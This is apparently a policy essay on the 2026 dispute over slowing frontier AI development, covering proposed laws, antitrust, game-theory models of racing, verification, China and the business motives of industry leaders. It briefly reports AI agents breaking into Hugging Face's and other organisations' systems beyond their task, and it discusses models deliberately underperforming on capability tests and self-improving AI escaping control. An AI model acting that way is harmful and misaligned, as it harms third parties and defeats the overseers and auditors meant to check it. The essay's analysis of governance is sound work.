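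Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. Its emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If time horizons continued to double every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, and a horizon of 27 hours would become one of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Amodei expects the danger to arrive within 6 to 12 months, before most of the measures would apply.

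### Objections to new law

#### Large companies may capture the rules

Regulation can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million spends 20 percent. The larger company might welcome that cost if it drove out smaller competitors. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage.

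Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold and as Amodei would by covering only frontier companies. An exemption doesn't help a start-up that grows quickly enough to reach the frontier, but by then it could probably afford to comply.

Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak, and there is better evidence of this. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the same scale of harm, so the draft would have done nothing about an agent like the one in the hosting example.

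Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger, perhaps partly because of such criticism.

The leaked draft is a good reason to distrust a law that an AI company writes, but it is a weak argument for having no law, because companies would then write all of their own rules. Congress could ignore Anthropic's draft and pass the SAFE AI Act, which a single company would have much less control over.

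#### Rules may age quickly

Amodei himself made this objection to the laws proposed in 2023 and 2024, and in June he repeated the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. SB 53's threshold illustrates the problem. If better algorithms make computing power three times as effective each year, a developer could match the capability of a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold.

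Congress could let an agency update the details, as the SAFE AI Act would, and embedded evaluators could supply the information that Hayek thought regulators lacked. But an agency with the discretion to change rules quickly can also use them to punish a company the president dislikes, which is why Amodei wanted protections against political favouritism in his June proposal. Such protections take time, so Congress would have to accept some delay to make the process fairer. An emergency power with quick court review seems a reasonable compromise, since the government could act within days but could not block a model indefinitely.

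In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono argues that a federal law should override state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Uniform rules would be cheaper for companies, but a weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave people with less protection than they have now, so the case for overriding them depends on how strong the federal law is.

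#### Other countries may not follow

Trump's objection, that slowing down would only help China, applies more to some new laws than to others. Reporting incidents takes a company little time, so requiring it could hardly make the United States lose its lead, whereas a cap on the growth of capabilities could. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, such as tighter controls on chip exports. Even if Amodei is wrong about the size of the lead, Trump's objection would count mainly against the strictest limits in the SAFE AI Act, which is not enough to support Huang's claim that no new laws are needed.

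## Whether rival companies and countries can slow down together

A company can want the whole AI industry to slow down and still have good reasons not to slow down by itself. If it did, its rivals would overtake it, and the most powerful models would arrive at about the same time. If those rivals were less careful, the world might be worse off. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published by Lawfare, Felstead (2026) points out that each company may believe it is the careful one and conclude that it should keep going. He thinks no laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter because none could be confident that the others would follow.

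Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### Two companies choosing a speed

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to develop AI slowly or fast. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A and then for B, counting both profit and safety.

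| | B slows down | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too but 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

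Now suppose they agree to slow down, and inspectors catch a company that cheats with probability *q* and impose a penalty of 2. Racing ahead alone is then worth 4 − 2*q* on average. The agreement holds if *q* is more than one half, because cheating is then worth less than the 3 a company gets by keeping the agreement.

To deter cheating, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty has to exceed the gain, which here is 1. With a penalty of 10, inspectors would need to catch only a little over a tenth of cheats. With a penalty below 1, the agreement would fail even if they caught every cheat. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company that expected to gain $1 billion.

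The choice changes if the company that races shares the danger it creates. Agents that hijacked much of the internet, for example, would also hurt their developer's business. Suppose this lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2. A company that expects its rival to slow down now does better by slowing down too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If it expects its rival to race, it still races, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down alone.

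Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the companies trust each other enough, they will slow down even without a penalty for racing. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing down is better if *p* is more than one half. But trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. If there are five, and one racer is enough to spoil the slowdown, each company must be about 84 percent confident that each of the other four will slow down (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), assuming that they decide independently.

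In his September essay, Amodei mostly assumes the prisoner's dilemma. He blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. But his evaluators could not punish anyone. Inspection without a penalty is enough only in the assurance game, where it lets companies see that their rivals have slowed down. In November he added a penalty, proposing that governments be able to block a model's training.

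Companies could also punish one another for cheating. If they face the same choice repeatedly, and each responds to cheating by going fast from then on, slowing down is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. (If *d* is that chance, the condition is 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*).) Recursive self-improvement weakens this threat, because a company whose AI builds its own successor might get too far ahead in one round for its rivals to respond.

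Amodei also thinks that caution can attract recruits. He wrote in November that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the example, this advantage in hiring would raise the 0 that a company gets for slowing down alone. If it rose above 1, A would slow down even if B raced. But B would still prefer to race, because it would get 4 instead of 3, so this "race to the top" could produce one careful company without slowing the industry.

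### Altman's objection to conditional promises

At Dreamforce, Altman criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if their rivals are. In 虎嗅网's Chinese account, he called this way of talking dangerous because the public would ask whether such a company would drop its standards as soon as a rival misbehaved. He said safety should not depend on what rivals do, according to Constantin (2026) in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*. He also thinks companies should be ready to slow down or even stop if they cannot continue safely, as 赵 reported in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*.

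Anthropic had made a roughly similar promise in June. Felstead quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify.

Altman is right about precautions that work regardless of what others do. A company that monitors its agents can stop them from attacking strangers even if its rivals monitor nothing, so it would have no excuse to wait for them. Amodei's plan partly meets this standard, since Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without conditions.

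The objection is weaker against a slowdown that goes beyond fixing known faults. Suppose a company's model passes every available test, but the company wants another year to study it before building a stronger one. If it waits alone, its rivals will build the stronger model anyway and the world will gain little time. So the company can reasonably agree to wait only if its rivals do too.

Such a promise also commits a company to little, since every company could make one, wait for the others and continue at full speed. It becomes credible when a company says what it would need to see from its rivals and how much it would slow down, which Amodei did not do in September.

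Altman does not object to coordination itself. In July he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, Axios reported. When he spoke at Dreamforce, OpenAI was already discussing common standards with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Competition law

Those discussions carry a legal risk. Amodei wrote in September that companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

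Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits for competition of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds of agreement, including those to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could be condemned this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

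Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient toward an agreement to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, Felstead writes, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

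The legal risk depends on how companies coordinate. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposes the most developed scheme. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. They would resume once someone had investigated the danger and put precautions in place. The scheme would begin a pause only after tests had found a particular danger, whereas the open letter of the same year asked for a six-month pause regardless of test results.

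Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described four ways to run the scheme. The table combines them with Felstead's assessment of the legal risk.

| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each company | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | A commitment among the companies | High, because a court could condemn it outright |
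| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tests everyone's models | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back its competitors |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Largely disappears |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its own training. Under the 2023 scheme, Anthropic and others would also have had to pause work on similar models. But Alaga and Schuett left open how to define "similar" and how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and companies with money at stake would argue about both.

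Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove the companies had an illegal agreement. In the two-company example, the inspection contract that solves the prisoner's dilemma could be the main evidence at trial.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. According to Stan, they rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

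Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the essay did not propose a specific speed. The Supreme Court also held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself establish a conspiracy. The private talks between three of the companies could be stronger evidence. But even a weak lawsuit could discourage cooperation, since it can take years and lead to further suits from state attorneys general.

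The companies' critics do not want Congress to remove this risk with an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from enforcement agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

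The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. That would help with shared tests or incident reports, but it would not stop consumers from suing. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring companies to stop at specified capability levels, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term. Among the bills now in Congress, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to such a statute.

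### The planned standards authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun discussing a common standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On the day of the Dreamforce keynote, OpenAI confirmed the work, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

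The three companies first wanted to set up oversight with the federal government. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This gives them little legal protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval does not excuse an agreement that Congress has not exempted.

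By late September the companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would operate without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The working group had a list of possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR founder Beth Barnes, but had not yet approached everyone on it.

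李 reports that the authority would support outside testing before a model's release, accredit auditors, set rules for reporting incidents and spell out how companies should keep their existing safety promises. None of these tasks limits the speed of development. The authority could supply the inspectors in the two-company example, but the companies would still need an agreement for the inspectors to enforce.

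The planned standards authority would also have less power than the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) identified as its model. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Membership in the AI authority would be voluntary, so a company could presumably leave when the rules became expensive.

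Membership is another problem. 李 reports that the founders did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round of assessments, and that some in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to newcomers. Companies left out can keep racing, but bringing them in on the founders' terms could harm competition. A government body could set the rules for every company instead of leaving that to three competitors.

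### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Inspectors have to find out whether a company is secretly improving its models. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies spend most of their computing power on serving customers. The proposal relies on auditors with the same access as privileged employees to compare a company's claims with what its processors are doing.

A company could cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data, because the computing power used would count as customer use. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. A company might also deliberately make its models do badly on capability tests. To catch this, auditors could retrain a model on AI research tasks to reveal what it can really do, and use other AI systems to search the company's research for signs of deliberate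 underperformance.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. If 500 people know about a secret training project, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰), which is more than the one half needed in the two-company example. Many employees also want a slower industry. Signers of the Pacing the Frontier letter included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). A company could reduce the risk of being reported by telling fewer people or letting AI agents do more of the secret work.

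Rivals need to know only whether a company has kept to the limit, so an auditor can tell them that without revealing the company's methods. This would protect trade secrets and reduce the antitrust risk that comes from competitors sharing plans. But the auditor has to report quickly, because a penalty deters much less if it comes after a company has secured the lead it cheated to get.

Verification looks difficult but feasible within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could, with little preparation, require companies to pace development today, though more preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. But auditors cannot enter a Chinese laboratory without Beijing's permission.

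### Whether a slowdown would give China the lead

Amodei shares part of Trump's fear that a slowdown would only benefit China. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best American models by only months. In December, Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index.

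The effect of a slowdown depends on the size of the American lead and how fast Chinese companies advance in the meantime. The table shows how many months of delay American companies could gain, compared with full speed, if they halved their pace until Chinese companies caught up.

| American lead at the start | Chinese companies stay at full pace | They fall to three-quarters pace | They fall to 60 percent pace |
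|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |

(If the lead is *L* months, the American pace is *f* and the Chinese pace is *c*, the delay is *L*(1 − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).)

Trump's objection is therefore strong if Chinese companies would continue at full pace. With a six-month lead, American companies could gain only six months before losing it, which is half the minimum Amodei hopes for. They could gain a year if Chinese progress slowed by a quarter.

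The AI Futures Project gives a reason to expect that a slowdown by American companies would slow Chinese companies somewhat. Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and may also steal algorithms or whole models. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The group does not estimate the size of this effect, and Chinese companies also make their own discoveries, so a reduction of a quarter is only a guess.

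The group proposes that the American government first limit risk as far as it can without falling behind, then tighten the limit if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China accelerates. This is the strategy from the repeated version of the two-company example, and it has the same weakness, because each country has to notice what the other is doing in time to respond.

A short lead also gives people less time to prepare. Altman warned at Dreamforce that open-weight models would match frontier models' ability to cause harm sooner than people expected, Huxiu reports. An agreement among American companies could delay this but not prevent it.

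### Export controls and Huang's opposition

Amodei wants to protect the American lead by keeping export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that these controls help preserve it. If so, the controls make a slowdown safer for the United States, because Chinese companies would find it harder to race ahead. In the two-company example, the controls would lower the reward for racing alone.

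Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and that the United States should want the world's developers to build on American technology. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

The small gap between Chinese and American models gives Huang's argument some support, since the controls have not kept Chinese companies far behind. But it does not show the controls failed, because the gap might have been smaller without them. The controls may also matter more as AI does more of the research, because a company with more chips can run more agents and experiments. Chinese companies that use American chips might remain dependent on the United States for years, but they could use those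 chips to catch up during an American slowdown.

Export controls may make an agreement harder. If the United States offered to slow down together but kept the controls, Chinese leaders could see the offer as an attempt to make a temporary lead permanent. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but it would give up its main protection against Chinese cheating. Amodei wants to negotiate and keep the controls, which is safer for Washington but gives Beijing less reason to agree.

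### The hotline and the Manchester Compact

Washington and Beijing have already agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a smaller step that doesn't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. The White House announced it during a state visit in September, and Amodei praised the White House in November for establishing it. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

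The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963. Within two months they had agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. AI training is more like an underground test, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its processors are serving customers or training a dangerous model.

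Britain wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could include the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20.

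None of those four subjects is a limit on speed, and the G20 cannot enforce what its members agree to. In early December Nvidia joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in signing ten general principles for responsible AI development, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Nvidia could sign them without accepting a slowdown. The compact's independent checks could do more to make a slowdown possible if China and the United States let the same inspectors into their laboratories, because a later agreement on speed would need inspectors with that access.

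## Commercial interests behind the two positions

Huang sells chips to AI companies, which might buy fewer of them during a slowdown. Amodei was preparing to sell Anthropic's shares to the public when he called for a slowdown. Critics have accused both men of arguing for whatever suits their businesses, and both have a great deal of money at stake.

### What the companies stood to gain or lose

Nvidia reported revenue of about $216 billion for the financial year ending in January 2026. About $194 billion came from its data-centre business, which sells AI chips and the equipment that connects them. Faster development means more training runs, which need more chips. Slower development might cost Nvidia less than this suggests, because Amodei wants businesses to adopt existing models at full speed, and running models for customers also takes chips. But Nvidia's high valuation rests partly on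 investors' expectation that its sales will keep growing, so even a modest slowdown could hurt the company.

Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia invested the full amount at the $380 billion valuation of Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, its stake would have been worth about $39 billion when Anthropic went public, ignoring dilution. That is less than three months of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Huang has a financial reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but a much bigger one to want every AI company to keep buying chips.

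Anthropic published its share filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The offering on 19 November was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million.

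Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by his count. Fortune put its total spending commitments at about $895 billion, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it had in the third, Anthropic would take in that much in a little under two years. At half that growth rate, it would need a little under three. A slowdown that reduced sales growth would therefore make these commitments harder to meet.

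Salesforce had less to gain or lose from the argument. Its venture arm has backed Anthropic since 2023, and the company expected to spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026. Salesforce built Koa, the model it launched at Dreamforce, on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models, according to Albertson. Benioff could sell both Koa and Claudeforce whether or not AI companies slowed down, as long as customers were not too frightened to buy.

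### Who backed Amodei

Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman promised to match the embedded evaluators. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though he wanted to work through the details. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed broader outside testing in an internal memo and warned that companies must take time to make AI safe, according to a Business Insider report quoted by Slashdot.

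These endorsements add little to Amodei's argument, because none of the four said how much slower development should be. Nadella endorsed testing and care, which Huang also supports. The endorsements do show that Anthropic's rivals did not treat the proposal as an attack on them. But all four men lead established AI companies, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Four critics

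#### Michael Burry

Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, called the executives' talk of slowing down "self-serving". *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic* (Griffing, 2026) reproduces his four objections.

First, Burry wrote that there is nothing to slow down because large language models "are not AI and won't be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This is mostly a dispute about words. Whatever the software is called, it was responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, and companies can slow its improvement.

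His second objection was that competitors are catching up fast and "slowing benefits incumbents". The Street, quoted by Slashdot, misreported this as a claim that fast competition benefits incumbents. His third was that public offerings need hype, and that "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" is hype. Both objections are claims about motive and are plausible enough to need testing.

Burry's last objection was that the warnings provide cover for slowing growth "as IPOs look to be pushed out". He was partly right about growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent in the third quarter, compared with 144 percent in the second. But growth of 47 percent a quarter would multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year, so Anthropic had little reason to hide it, and the company went public less than ten weeks after he wrote. Burry has interests of his own, since in 2025 his fund disclosed options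 that would pay off if Nvidia's shares fell.

#### Yann LeCun

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that in 2019 Amodei had called GPT-2 too dangerous to publish openly. "I made fun of them then," he wrote. OpenAI, where Amodei then helped lead research, initially withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

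That false alarm is a good reason to discount Amodei's forecasts, including his estimate that AI could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. It has less bearing on the July attack, which had already happened. OpenAI also did in 2019 what Huang now recommends when it held back a product because it was not confident that the product was safe.

LeCun made a fuller argument in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, calling the recent incidents "totally preventable" and blaming "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. OpenAI's missed warnings support this view. But he also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which does not fit METR's finding that many of them recognised the attack as outside their task.

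Yann LeCun thinks Amodei is "completely deluded" under the influence of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs, so he too has something to gain if people trust Anthropic less.

#### Timnit Gebru

Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as autonomous weapons. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of presenting "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She said they were lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws, and called the result regulatory capture.

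In a passage from her Wired interview, reposted by Moskovitz (2026), she compares a model that goes "rogue" to a bridge that collapses. People ask who built the bridge so badly, not why it decided to fall, and builders need permits before they start. The comparison is a useful warning against excusing companies by blaming their software. It also supports requiring approval in advance, which brings her closer to the licensing Amodei proposed in June than to Huang's reliance on market forces.

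Gebru's charge about liability fits Amodei poorly, because he wants to keep lawsuits and add regulation. Her charge of distraction also fits him poorly. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. But Gebru is right that attention is limited, and a law written only for catastrophes could miss smaller harms. Anthropic's leaked draft bill had this fault because it set a threshold of $1 billion in damage.

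#### Dave Karpf

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by making rivals adopt practices it already follows, and that Anthropic could drop any proposal that got in its way.

Karpf's practical objection is that evaluators would struggle to stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an inspector who does similar work alongside its employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that matching the employees' pay would make inspectors dependent on the industry's money. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. METR took no payment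 from Anthropic for its assessment, which reduces the danger, but its staff may still hope for jobs there. A government could require a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have inspected.

Karpf concludes that governments should decide the pace of AI development. By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would give them much of that power, so he and Karpf now disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should help write the rules.

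### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed.

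The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called the signatories "a rare coalition". They include Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed too. Some signatories have businesses that compete with Anthropic or might gain from its troubles, but most do not.

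*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisation accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The first charge is the most damaging, and Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing supports it. He describes self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei can answer that this is why he wants everyone to slow down together. But shareholders did not force the plan on him. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of shares lets the founders control Anthropic more or less indefinitely, so they could choose a slower plan if they were willing to accept the losses.

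Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Twelve days later, Amodei announced a delay to its next large training run.

The statement gives people good reason to distrust Anthropic's account of itself, but it does not weaken the case for slowing AI development, which many of the signatories support more strongly than Amodei does. The signatories single out Anthropic because it uses its reputation for safety to its advantage, and they do not claim that its rivals are safer.

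### Motive and truth

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a motive, including several of the critics, but a motive doesn't make an argument unsound. Huang would profit if safety were purely an engineering problem, and it might still be one. Motives matter when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something. METR's investigators read the transcripts of the July attack, so nobody has to rely on Amodei's account of it. His honesty matters much more for his forecast of the next 6 to 12 months, which depends partly on models the public cannot see.

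If a listener gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, and the speaker would make it whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change that estimate. If the speaker is three times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to about 43 percent (odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4). A statement that harms the speaker's own interests usually carries more weight, because people seldom accept such harm to say something they do not believe.

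| Statement | Cost to the speaker | Would he gain by saying it even if it were false? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: businesses get only 5 to 10 percent of AI's potential value | None | Yes, because it encourages them to buy more |
| Amodei: the United States should keep its chip export controls | Little | Yes, because they hold back Chinese rivals |
| Amodei: governments should be able to block frontier models | Possible delays to Anthropic's own models | Only if he expected Anthropic to pass more easily than its rivals |
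| Anthropic: Claude broke into outside organisations' systems | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits | Hardly |
| Huang: run as fast as you can, with no new laws | None | Yes, because it supports chip sales |
| Huang: companies should do ten times as much evaluation | None | Yes, because evaluation needs chips too |
| Huang: don't release a product you doubt | Customers that delay launches may buy fewer chips | Probably not |

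Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents is the most convincing evidence for Amodei's side, since the organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Huang's advice to hold back doubtful products, which Amodei accepts, goes against his commercial interests more than anything else he said. His advice to run fast does not go against them, so the fact that he gives it is almost no evidence that it is right, and listeners have to judge it on his reasons.

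*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that both men also appeared at the White House on 29 September, when Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. Taking part had little downside for either man, and refusing would have offended the president.

LeCun's criticism illustrates a limit of this test. Giving a warning that harms one's own interests shows that the speaker believes it, but the speaker could still be deluded.

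### Warnings as advertising

In front of Salesforce's customers, Amodei talked about standards and good practice, in much milder terms than in his essay. That is roughly the opposite of what he should do if his warnings are advertising, since these are the people who buy from him. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share filing told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned such risks only briefly and played down the danger. The statement is also weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, because companies list every risk they can think of in these documents to help protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders.

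Amodei's warnings have also drawn hostility. The day before Dreamforce, Trump accused him of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told investors its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. LeCun, a critic of Amodei, calls the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which contradicts Burry's explanation of why Amodei makes the warnings.

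A reputation for caution is more valuable commercially than predictions of disaster. It can attract staff and reassure businesses that worry about what an agent might do with their data. After Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store, so even a stand that put government business at risk brought in customers. Advertising is therefore a weak explanation for why Amodei predicts disaster, but a much better one for why he presents Anthropic as the company that takes disaster seriously.

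### Freezing the race

Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the AI race, and a company in the lead might want to stop the race while it is ahead. Whether a slowdown would help that company depends on the kind of limit. Suppose company A has a capability score of 100, company B has 90, and both gain 5 points a month, so B is two months behind.

| Rule | A's score after two months | B's score after two months | Time B then needs to reach A's score |
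|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 110 | 100 | 2 months |
| Both develop at half pace | 105 | 95 | 4 months |
| Neither may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | None |

In September, Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, which would double the leading developer's advantage in time. In November, he saw more promise in blocking models above certain capability thresholds until their safety catches up. That rule would stop the leader first and eliminate its advantage, so it would be an odd change to make if he only wanted to protect Anthropic's position.

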